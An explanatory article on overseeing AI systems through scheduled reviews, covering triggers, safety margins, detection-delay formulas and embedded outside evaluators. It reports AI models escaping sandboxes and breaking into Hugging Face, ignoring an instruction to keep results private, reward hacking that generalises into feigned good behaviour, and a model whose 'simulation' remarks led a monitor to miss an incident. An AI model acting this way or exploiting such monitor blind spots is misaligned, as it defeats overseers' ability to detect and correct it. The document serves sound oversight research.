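# Overseeing and evaluating AI systems at scheduled checkpoints

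## What checkpoint oversight is and where it is used

In checkpoint oversight, people supervise an AI system by examining it, or its work, at particular times rather than continuously. An examination counts as a checkpoint if the people doing it can still change what happens next, for example by holding back a release, withdrawing a permission, correcting the system's instructions or ordering more training. Between checkpoints, the system runs or continues training without human examination. Examples include testing a model before it goes on sale and reading an AI agent's logs every month. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Machine-learning engineers also use "checkpoint" to mean a saved copy of a model in training; calling that a "snapshot" avoids confusion.

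### Monitoring, approval and review

Under continuous monitoring, unlike checkpoint oversight, something, usually software, observes the system for as long as it runs. When every action needs approval, the system stops at each step until a person lets it continue. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort human roles by their causal effect and call the approving person a gate, because no output occurs without that person's act. A supervisor is a switch if the process runs unless they step in. On an older scale of automation levels, the human's role changes in kind between level 5, where the computer acts if the human approves, and level 6, where the human has a limited time to veto.

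A checkpoint can be a gate or a switch. A release review is a gate if the developer will not ship the model without a sign-off. A weekly audit of logs is a slow switch. Baum and Laux call it asynchronous because the decisions in the log have already taken effect and the auditor can only influence later ones. For example, an audit on Friday cannot recall an email that an agent sent on Tuesday. They treat batches differently, because if outputs are held until someone has reviewed the whole batch, the review still comes in time, however long the wait. So the number of days between reviews matters less than whether outputs take effect before someone reviews them.

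*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight. Control consists of operational measures that act before or during operation to prevent failures, such as programmed limits, a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) or a person who must approve a step. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, and serves to detect failures, repair them or change incentives. The paper classes audits before deployment and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, as oversight, although they take place before release. Such work identifies a problem but leaves the remedy to something else, such as a filter, a restriction or a refusal to release. In the paper's account, preventive oversight therefore always depends on control, since a review with no such measure behind it only produces a report.

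They acknowledge that the distinction is not perfectly sharp. One can describe a factory line with a human quality inspector as two systems, one overseeing the other, or as a single system that includes a human. They ask managers to state which description they use and how the supervision is supposed to work.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide and intervene. Its template for documenting such a loop sorts both monitoring and interventions into real-time, scheduled and conditional. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on a patient acts in real time. A review on the first Monday of the month is scheduled, and one that follows an accident is conditional. Checkpoint oversight covers the scheduled and conditional kinds. The template records the timing of monitoring and intervention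 separately, so it can also describe a common mixture in which software monitors in real time and people intervene on a schedule.

### Three settings

Most checkpoints for AI models have so far come just before release. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes evaluation before deployment as the dominant approach. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) write in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that outside evaluators have typically worked through an API, which lets them query a model without seeing the developer's internal systems. For example, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed the risks of OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release in November 2025 and published a summary (METR, *November 2025 progress report*, 2025).

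Developers can also test snapshots of a model during training. Charnock and colleagues cite a measurement from OpenAI's model o3 that shows the benefit. During a stretch of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, the rate at which the model remarked in its written reasoning that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to over 20%. A single test at the end would have shown only the final rate. A worse possibility, which they take from the evaluation group Apollo Research, is that scheming, where a model appears to follow instructions while pursuing another aim, becomes more frequent in mid-training and is then no longer visible in the final model.

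In the second setting, the review covers a company. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, independent of product releases, so it can cover models that developers keep for internal use and may never put through a release evaluation. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, though they could not have made it highly robust.

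That conclusion applies to the period from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months, so the finding started to go out of date as soon as that period ended. The exercise was a voluntary pilot, and a company could have left silently at any point before approving the use of its information. METR planned to repeat the process late in the year, and its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists an exercise dated August to October 2026 as well as the spring one.

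In the third setting, people review work that a system has already done. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors of a university statistics course for three months. An AI learning assistant helped 159 students with their exercises, and the tutors read anonymised logs of the conversations, looked for undesirable answers and gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. The researchers expect this kind of review to become more common, because reviewers can cover more conversations when they don't have to be present for them.

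The tutors complained mainly that the task was repetitive and that they could not see what their feedback achieved. The second complaint had some basis, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before it affected students, and fed it into the assistant only once. For much of the term, then, the weekly readings were hardly checkpoints in the full sense, since the assistant did not change in response to what the tutors found. Improvements to the interface made the work more stimulating, but the tutors still doubted that their feedback had an effect. Eight tutors on one course cannot establish how common this problem is, though it would arise in any review whose results are not used.

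### Why people review at intervals

The most obvious reason for using checkpoints is that few people have the expertise to do this work, and they are not available to every developer every week. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking a subset of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI after internal models had escaped a sandbox and broken into the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Charnock and colleagues report that the scale of the incident forced the investigators to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

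Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that thoroughly testing an agent's behaviour over many steps costs so much more than testing a single chatbot answer that most organisations using agents cannot afford reliable coverage. Agents also produce plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than a person can read them properly.

Asking a person to approve each step as it comes leads to approval fatigue, which Mitchell and colleagues document at length. Users who face one request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. Passive watching works little better, since people are poor at staying vigilant over long periods, as Gaube and colleagues note. A review at intervals at least lets a rested person look at a selection of the work with time to think.

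Companies face the same pressures when choosing between annual and continuous internal audits. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), annual audits are the professional baseline for high-risk areas, but at an AI developer the findings can be out of date before the next audit. Continuous auditing identifies problems as they arise and spares staff repeated requests for logs and walkthroughs, but it requires monitoring infrastructure, engineers to maintain it and digital skills that internal audit teams often lack. The paper proposes combining the two. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly recommends matching the frequency of an audit to how quickly its subject changes, so a company's governance needs a deep review less often than its models do.

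Some researchers consider periodic checks insufficient. Mitchell and colleagues argue that neither testing an agent before deployment nor inspecting its finished outputs can catch every failure, so people must also assess its actions while it runs. They want these people to have better support than they now get, through interfaces that slow them down at the right points, rotation of duties, and training in the signs of fatigue. Charnock and colleagues want outside evaluators to work continuously inside a developer, with access like an employee's, and accept periodic reviews only as an interim measure.

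These objections are strongest when harm is quick and irreversible. Manheim and Homewood describe a speed mismatch, in which damage occurs faster than a person can understand and react. A monthly review is useless for preventing such damage. It is less clear whether a person watching in real time would do better, given the evidence on fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues themselves collect. The case for periodic review is much stronger when harm builds up slowly or someone can still undo it.

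### Checkpoints combined with automated monitoring

Organisations usually combine the two. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI ran an automated monitor over its internal coding agents for five months and tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the monitor, and none set off an alert at the highest level. Human teams reviewed the flagged conversations, which amounted to roughly one run in ten thousand or fewer. OpenAI also says that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. This is encouraging but a weak test, because it doesn't show what both the employees and the monitor missed.

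A monitor can also help people decide where to look without waiting for alarms. Charnock and colleagues describe diffuse control monitoring, in which AI graders score many transcripts to produce overall figures and people inspect a smaller sample by hand.

Checkpoint oversight with no monitor between reviews is rarer, but it is useful to analyse first because it isolates what human review alone can do. It also fairly describes the oversight of faults that a monitor does not recognise. The next human review may be the first real chance to find such a fault, even if the software has scored millions of runs in the meantime.

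### The parts of a schedule

Suppose a company reviews the logs of a coding agent every four weeks. Its schedule has six parts:

1. The trigger is the condition that makes a review due. Here it is a date; it could also be an amount of computation or capability gained, or an event such as a security incident. A review that an event brings forward from its regular date is an off-cycle review.
2. The review interval is the time between two consecutive checkpoints. Its symbol is τ, the Greek letter tau, so here τ = 4 weeks.
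3. The examination is what the reviewers actually do: which logs they read, which tests they run, what access they have.
4. The decision rule links findings to actions. The company might suspend the agent's access to customer data, for instance, if it finds a single unauthorised transfer.
5. Learning from the result means using what the reviewers found to correct the agent, its training or the review itself.
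6. The choice of the next date may simply repeat the four weeks. The company may also return sooner after a bad finding, or pick a date that nobody can predict.

The detection probability p measures the quality of the examination. It is the chance that a review finds a fault that is present and visible when the review takes place. If p = 0.7, reviewers will on average find seven out of ten such faults. The probability p excludes faults that came and went between two reviews without leaving a trace, which even a perfect examination would not find.

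Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying coverage, detection and remediation to get a rough measure of supervision as a whole. If the company's reviewers read half of the logs, notice 80% of the faults in what they read and correct 90% of those, the measure is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. For a fault that shows up in only one log, the first two factors give p = 0.4, half the reviewers' 80% detection rate, because they read only half of the logs.

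A shorter τ and a higher p both take more of reviewers' time, so a company with a fixed number of hours may have to trade one for the other. The severity of this tradeoff depends on what the reviewers examine. If they read logs every two weeks instead of every four, each meeting has half the hours but also half as many logs, so p need not fall much. But a set of tests on a model takes as long after two weeks as after four, so halving the hours means leaving tests out.

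## What makes a review due, and how much margin it needs

The simplest trigger for a review is a date, which suits a coding agent whose behaviour changes little from month to month. The models behind such agents change less evenly. A developer may finish no new models for a quarter and then release two in a fortnight, so developers have also tied reviews to computation, capability and events. All of these triggers sometimes bring a review too late. Developers usually allow for this with a safety margin, acting on test results that are still well below the level they consider dangerous. How large the margin needs to be depends on how fast models improve and how long the developer needs to respond.

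### Dates and computation

The main advantage of a fixed date is that outsiders can check whether a review happened on time, but it doesn't account for how much has changed since the last review. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain why they updated the International AI Safety Report, a survey for policymakers first published in January 2025, before the next annual edition. Since the start of the year, the best systems' scores had risen from about 5% to about 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by experts from over 100 fields, and from about 10% to about 25% on FrontierMath, whose problems take experts hours or days.

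A computation trigger ties reviews to the amount of training instead. Anthropic has used effective compute for this, a measure that multiplies the computation spent on a model by the efficiency of the training methods. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, gives an example in which a year of ordinary progress triples both computation and efficiency, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that pace, a fourfold rise takes about 7.6 months, since 9^(7.6/12) is about 4. If two years' worth of progress then happens in one, effective compute grows 81-fold in that year (9 × 9), and a fourfold rise takes 3.8 months. A developer that reviews its models after every fourfold rise would then review them twice as often without changing its rule.

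The ninefold figure is an illustration, and real progress may come from sources that are harder to count. Bengio and colleagues say that the gains of 2025 came largely without larger training runs, at a time when all major developers were using reinforcement learning to improve their models' reasoning. Effective compute does in principle include better methods, but estimating how much extra computation a new method is worth requires testing the model. The trigger then depends on the same tests it is supposed to schedule. A plain count of computation is easier to apply but would have missed much of the progress in 2025.

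### Capability and events

A trigger can also refer directly to what a model can do. In 2024 Anthropic changed its danger threshold for a model's ability to replicate and adapt autonomously so that reaching it would trigger further evaluation and faster work on safeguards. Previously, a model that reached the threshold would automatically have needed stronger safeguards.

A capability trigger only works if somebody notices that the model has reached the level, and finding out takes a review. In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic (2026) concluded that it did not, but added that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the assessment was more subjective than the company would like. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already promised a report on sabotage risk for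 every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. This avoids the difficulty because developers can usually tell that a new model is better than a known one, even when they can't tell whether it has passed an absolute level of danger.

Event triggers avoid this problem, because a release or a break-in is plain to see. Release has been the usual trigger, but a review due at release would have come too late for both of the incidents that OpenAI reported within a week in July 2026. One was the Hugging Face break-in, in which internal models were trying to cheat on a test of hacking ability. In the other, an unreleased model ignored an instruction to keep its results private, got onto the internet and posted them on a public code-sharing site. As Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* points out, neither incident involved a version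 that the public could use.

A developer can also make every incident trigger a review, but this depends on someone noticing the incident, and the first harm has already happened by then. The developer must also decide which incidents count. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. That is one side's allegation in a lawsuit, but if the number is anywhere near right, a full off-cycle review after every incident would overwhelm the reviewers, while a rule that counted only the most serious incidents would miss warning signs.

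### Anthropic's schedule from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has published its rules and some of its failures to follow them, so its policy shows how a schedule works in practice. The first version, of September 2023, required an evaluation after every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months. It also required a margin, so that a model that passed the tests would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. Anthropic also committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Under that commitment, the margin determines how much time the company has to prepare the safeguards.

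A year later, Anthropic reported that its most recent evaluations had missed the three-month deadline by only three days. The teams had used the extra time to improve elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its best performance. Anthropic had also found that the three-month interval forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and over better methods. This is the conflict between τ and p that arises with any fixed set of tests. Version 2.0 of the policy, released in October 2024, therefore extended the interval to six months.

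Anthropic had more trouble with the margin. In one domain it had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the sixfold distance, and it admitted that its techniques could not give confident predictions of this sort. It had relied instead on observation and rough estimates, and considered the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. The new version dropped the sixfold figure and required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold, with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change the results.

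Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 as version 3.0 and has amended it several times since. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, now requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly available models and the riskiest internal ones. The report describes what the models can do, which safeguards are in place and why the company believes the benefits justify the risks. The policy sets no numerical margin and no separate interval for the tests behind the report, so Anthropic decides when to run them.

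Each report describes the situation on a coverage date, which may be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic introduced this date in July so that its staff would not have to work in last-minute changes, and it expects more thorough reports as a result. But the gap also makes the information older. If the company publishes every six months and uses the full 30 days, the information in the latest report will be about seven months old shortly before the next one appears.

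Two kinds of off-cycle analysis are supposed to fill this gap. Anthropic must publish one when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed. Because the comparison is always with models that have had such an analysis, a series of small improvements will eventually trigger the requirement. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of *determining* that an internal model could pose risks significantly above those of all the models it has analysed. If it reaches that determination only after two months of internal use, the public analysis may come three months after use began. Anthropic also revisits decisions to use such models between reports in the next Risk Report, long after those decisions have taken effect.

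Outside review comes later still. Anthropic requires it only if a report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and the published version omits information that matters for judging the risk, or if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it. The reviewers receive the report within a week of its submission to the board, and the company asks them for public comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy have already approved the report and decided what it means for deployment. A critical comment could still change later decisions, but it would come too late to block that one. Anthropic says it will try to work towards finishing these reviews before the board's own.

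GovAI notes that company frameworks like this have also served as a foundation for laws, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Anthropic addresses the laws' requirements in separate documents, so meeting its own deadlines does not by itself show that it has met the legal ones.

### How large the margin has to be

Suppose that capability doubles every D months. After t months it has grown by a factor of 2^(t/D). The worst case for a schedule is a model just below the action level at one review, because nobody looks again until τ months later. When the next review finds the problem, the developer needs a further r months to respond, for instance to build better filters or tighten its security. Over the whole period capability grows by

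2^((τ + r)/D)

and the action level has to lie below the dangerous level by at least this factor.

The figures that Bengio and colleagues cite give a starting point for D. Between January and August 2025, the length of software tasks that the best systems could complete with 50% success rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours. Tripling in about seven months means doubling every 4.4 months at most. With D = 4 and reviews every six months, capability grows by a factor of 2^(6/4) = 2.8 between two reviews. Allowing one more month for the response raises that factor to 2^(7/4) = 3.4. The developer would then have to act as soon as a model reached about 30% of the dangerous level.

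The table gives the margin for other intervals and speeds, always with one month for the response.

| Review interval | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 3 months | 1.4 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.4 | 11.3 |
| 12 months | 3.1 | 9.5 | 90.5 |

If progress becomes twice as fast, the required margin is squared, rising from 3.4 to 11.3. One of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy is a doubling of the speed of AI progress, caused by AI systems that do AI research. If that happened, a margin set for six-month reviews at D = 4 would be far too small. The developer could instead keep the margin and shorten the interval. Solving the formula for the interval gives τ = D × log₂(margin) − r, which is two and a half months for a margin of 3.4 and D = 2.

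At an illustrative pace of ninefold growth in effective compute per year, Anthropic's old sixfold margin would last 9.8 months. In the worst case, evaluations every three months would leave 6.8 of those months to respond, and evaluations every six months would leave 3.8. Moving from three months to six would therefore have cut the response time by almost half even with the sixfold margin in place. Anthropic dropped the fixed margin in the same revision that lengthened the interval.

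Whether the longer interval was a mistake depends on how much better the tests became. The formula assumes that a test measures a model's ability correctly, but a weak test understates it. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which testers let the model try several times and count the best attempt, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers. If such techniques would have raised a result by half, the developer has to multiply its margin by 1.5, from 3.4 to about 5. At D = 4, going from three months to six raises the required margin by a factor of 1.7. Better testing makes up for that increase only if hurried tests understate capability by a factor at least 1.7 times that of careful ones. Anthropic thought the risk of substantial understatement in its 2024 tests was low, which weakens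 this argument for six months, though better methods are also useful in later rounds.

### Why task length is a rough guide

The doubling time of about four months comes from a measure built by METR, which Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. No single test was easy enough for the weakest models and hard enough for the strongest, so METR combined three sets of tasks. One set consisted of 66 small steps from software work that each take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, and another included research problems that take an expert up to eight hours. METR rated every task by the time a skilled human needs to complete it. A model's score is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time.

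This makes it possible to compare models that are years apart, but the dangers that developers worry about aren't measured in hours. One threshold in Anthropic's policy concerns models that could replace the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new biological weapon. Success on longer software tasks may be weak evidence that a model can do this. The length of the tasks a model can complete could double twice without bringing it closer to the threshold, or a single round of training could give it the one skill it lacked. The 50% success standard is also arbitrary. It may be far too low for an attack that fails if any step goes wrong, and too high for one that an attacker can easily repeat.

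Even a good measurement of test performance may not carry over to other conditions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative outside the specific settings of the test. The formula is therefore better for comparing schedules than for certifying one. It can show, for example, that annual reviews need nearly three times the margin of six-monthly ones at the 2025 pace, but not that a model at 30% of some dangerous task length is safe.

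### Gains after the review and sudden changes

The calculation so far assumes that capability grows smoothly and that a developer has to train a new model to get more of it, but neither is reliably true. Once a model has passed its tests, the developer or a customer can give it a web browser, better instructions or more time to think, and it may then do things that it could not do in the test. Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed for this by making an evaluation due after six months of accumulated improvements, whether or not the company had trained a larger model. Because this trigger also depends on elapsed time, it may come too late if all six months' worth of improvement arrives in the first week.

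A model can cross some thresholds without becoming more capable. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI systems, meaning systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend, applies to models that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, as well as a moderate ability to act on their own and deceive. A company can move a model past this threshold in an afternoon by granting it new permissions, and no margin in test scores protects against that. A review should therefore be due before a model receives a new tool or wider permissions.

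Abrupt changes during training are harder to deal with, because nobody decides on them. In 2024 Anthropic could still justify its lack of a margin by pointing to smooth progress. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities (what a model tends to do) might change suddenly with scale.

Anthropic's study *From shortcuts to sabotage* gives evidence of such a change in propensities. It examines reward hacking, where a model collects the reward for a training task without doing what the task was for. A model might make a program pass its automatic tests without making it work. According to the company's summary, which arngrimr quotes in *When 'Successful' Safety Evaluations Become the Trap*, the model's scores on every misalignment evaluation the researchers ran rose sharply at the point in training where it learned to hack its rewards. Nobody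 had trained or instructed it to misbehave in these other ways. When the researchers asked the model about its goals, it reasoned about how to pretend to be well behaved.

arngrimr is unimpressed and thinks the result hardly surprising, since people who get away with one shortcut look for others. But for a review schedule it makes little difference whether the link was predictable in hindsight. A review shortly before the model discovered the hack would have found low scores and no reason to return early. The margin formula has no remedy for this. If capability or bad behaviour can jump by some factor J between two reviews, the developer has to multiply its margin by J, and it does not know J before the jump.

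One study of one developer's training cannot show how often such jumps occur. Other changes have been more gradual. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favoured what the grader seemed to want over users' instructions as reinforcement learning went on. Remarks about being under evaluation also increased over a stretch of o3's training. Developers can follow such gradual changes by testing a handful of snapshots.

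The reward-hacking result suggests a better trigger for a review than a date. If other misbehaviour appears when a model starts to cheat, a developer can watch for cheating and make a full review due as soon as it becomes more frequent. Automatic checks on training tasks can detect some of this cheating, and reviewers can go back through saved snapshots to find where the change began. The trigger would still miss a jump that had another cause, and a model that cheated without setting off the checks.

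### Evaluators inside the company

Developers and evaluators have also looked for ways to depend less on triggers. One is to have outside evaluators work inside the company all the time, so that nobody has to call them in. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge within days. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that includes working with an independent auditor or evaluator.

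Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators who only receive a model to test cannot detect several kinds of risk. Tests of the last snapshot before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the most serious risks come from models the company uses internally, which might interfere with the training of their successors. Many risks also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, such as whether its monitors cover every place where agents run.

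How far the new arrangements achieve this depends on their terms. The most extensive so far is Anthropic's with METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators have more restrictive terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is reviewing one chapter of the August Risk Report and needs approval to publish.

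OpenAI chose separate projects with fixed scopes. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the measures that control them and whether anyone would notice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on the quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations. METR will begin by studying misbehaviour in a single training run, OpenAI's largest using reinforcement learning. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that this scope is narrower than the survey METR had proposed.

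OpenAI's projects have start and end dates, so for scheduling purposes they are long reviews, though with unusually good access. OpenAI has so far agreed only in outline to follow-up work, such as a second Transluce assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. A fault that appears after a team leaves won't be reviewed until the next team arrives. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which he regards as the main job of an embedded evaluator.

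Assessors' access to employees is also disputed. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff may talk freely only to employees on an approved list and must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with others. None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says that employees are the ones who tell evaluators what they are missing. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, called Altman's September pledge an overpromise that the company was quietly walking back. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

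These restrictions matter more for an embedded evaluator than for a visiting one, who mainly needs the model to run a set of tests. An embedded evaluator stays to learn about things nobody thought to put on a list, and these turn up in messages and chance conversations. Apollo has at least kept the right to explain publicly what it could not examine, so readers can judge how much its conclusions cover.

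The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has over 100 signatories, asks that evaluators have access, have no other significant business with the company they assess, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture seems to conflict with the condition on other business. The two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out, and Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly.

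Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that the nonprofit evaluator METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it examines, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building shared with some of them. Anthropic announced its terms a month after Gyges wrote, and the right to publish without a veto meets part of his objection. His point about authority stands, because the six reviewers can publish a fault they find but cannot stop a training run. They may look at almost anything, but they have to choose what to look at and when, so a fault can go unnoticed between reviews.

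A regulator's supervisors stay in a bank whether or not the bank likes their findings. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes writing embedded evaluators into law, along with risk assessments, testing and audits, and limits on the speed of development. A law could stop a company from ending evaluators' access, but it would not by itself supply more evaluators, or evaluators with fewer personal ties to the industry.

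## How long a problem goes unnoticed

Evaluators who visit a company at intervals, or who work inside it but can look at only part of it, will find some faults late. The detection delay is the time from the start of a fault to its discovery. The average delay depends on the review interval τ, the detection probability p, and whether the fault is still present when the evaluators arrive. A persistent fault, such as a permission that an agent received by mistake and kept, lasts until someone corrects it. A transient fault, such as an agent's use of a forbidden website during a single task, ends by itself and may leave no trace.

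### Faults that last until someone corrects them

Suppose first that reviewers never miss a persistent fault, so p = 1. If the fault is equally likely to start at any moment, the wait until the next review is equally likely to be anything between zero and τ. The expected delay is therefore τ/2, or 15 days with reviews every 30 days.

If reviewers can miss the fault, it stays in place until a later review. When each review finds it with the same probability p, whatever happened at earlier reviews, finding it takes 1/p reviews on average. The first of these comes after τ/2 on average, and each of the remaining 1/p − 1 adds a full interval:

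τ/2 + τ(1/p − 1) = τ(1/p − 1/2)

With τ = 30 days and p = 0.5, the expected delay is 30 × 1.5 = 45 days, three times as long as with perfect reviews. One fault in eight goes unnoticed for more than 90 days, because any 90-day period contains three reviews and the chance that all three miss the fault is 0.5³ = 1/8.

The formula also helps in choosing between frequent and thorough reviews. Reviews every 30 days with p = 0.8 give an expected delay of 22.5 days. Reviews every 15 days give the same delay if p falls to 0.5, so halving the interval helps only if the shorter reviews find more than half of the faults. If a review that takes half the time is half as likely to find a fault, p drops to 0.4 and the delay rises to 30 days. Anthropic faced this choice when it lengthened its interval in 2024.

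Uneven intervals make the expected delay longer. If reviews come alternately after 10 and 50 days, the average interval is still 30 days, but five out of six faults start in the long gaps. With perfect reviews, the expected delay is then 21.7 days instead of 15. Holding the next review early therefore does not fully make up for postponing one.

Some faults become obvious before the next scheduled review. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that caused the model to flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI missed the problem before launch but began withdrawing the update three days later, according to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* models failures that are discovered at an inspection or when symptoms appear, whichever comes first. If symptoms always appear after three days,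 reviews every 30 days that catch every fault reduce the expected delay only from 3 days to 2.85. Periodic reviews help far more with faults that nobody would otherwise notice.

### When every review has the same blind spot

The formula assumes that each review is independent of the last. In practice the same people often use the same tools, so whatever made them miss a fault in March will make them miss it again in April. Suppose reviewers find half of all faults at the first review after the fault begins and can never recognise the other half. A company that measured its detection probability over many new faults would get p = 0.5 and expect an average delay of 45 days. But half of the faults would last 15 days on average, and the other half would last until something other than the regular reviews exposed them.

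Even in a milder version, the delay is much longer than the formula suggests. Suppose half the faults are easy to find, with p = 0.9, and half are hard, with p = 0.1, so the average is again 0.5. The expected delay is about 18 days for an easy fault and 285 for a hard one, or 152 days overall. After one review, 90% of the remaining faults are hard ones, and the next review has, on average, only an 18% chance of finding each remaining fault. A second review by the same method therefore finds far fewer faults than the first.

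In July 2026, Anthropic searched its records for cases in which Claude had got onto the internet during tests of hacking ability. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic later explained that staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident. Repeating the July search would not have uncovered these transcripts if it left them out each time, and they came up only because the later task selected records in a different way.

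Another blind spot came from the model's own reasoning. Anthropic tested whether new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after a run, would have caught the incidents. They missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5 because the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the run as one where nothing real was at stake. Running that monitor daily instead of monthly would probably just repeat the same mistake. For a second review to be as useful as the first, a company has to change something about it, such as the reviewers, the tool or the selection of records. A later section covers what makes p high or low.

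### Faults that end by themselves

If a transient fault leaves no trace, reviewers can find it only while it is happening. Let it last d days, with d shorter than τ. A review takes place during those days only if the fault starts less than d days before the review, and the chance of that is d/τ. The reviewers must then also notice it, so the chance of catching it is

p × d/τ

If a fault lasts two days and reviews take place every 30 days, the chance of catching it is only 6.7%, even with p = 1. Reviews would have to take place every four days to have an even chance of catching it. If a fault lasts longer than the interval between reviews (d > τ), at least one review takes place during the fault.

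The test runs in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. If Anthropic had kept no records and had checked its tests at one moment every 30 days, it would have had a 1.4% to 4.7% chance of catching a given run. Checking once a week would have raised this to between 6% and 20%.

A fault is more likely to be caught if it recurs. If a two-day fault occurs ten times at unrelated moments, reviews every 30 days that detect any fault present at the time have about a 50% chance of catching at least one occurrence. Catching one may be enough to reveal that the system tends to fail this way, though the reviewers would not know how often it had happened before.

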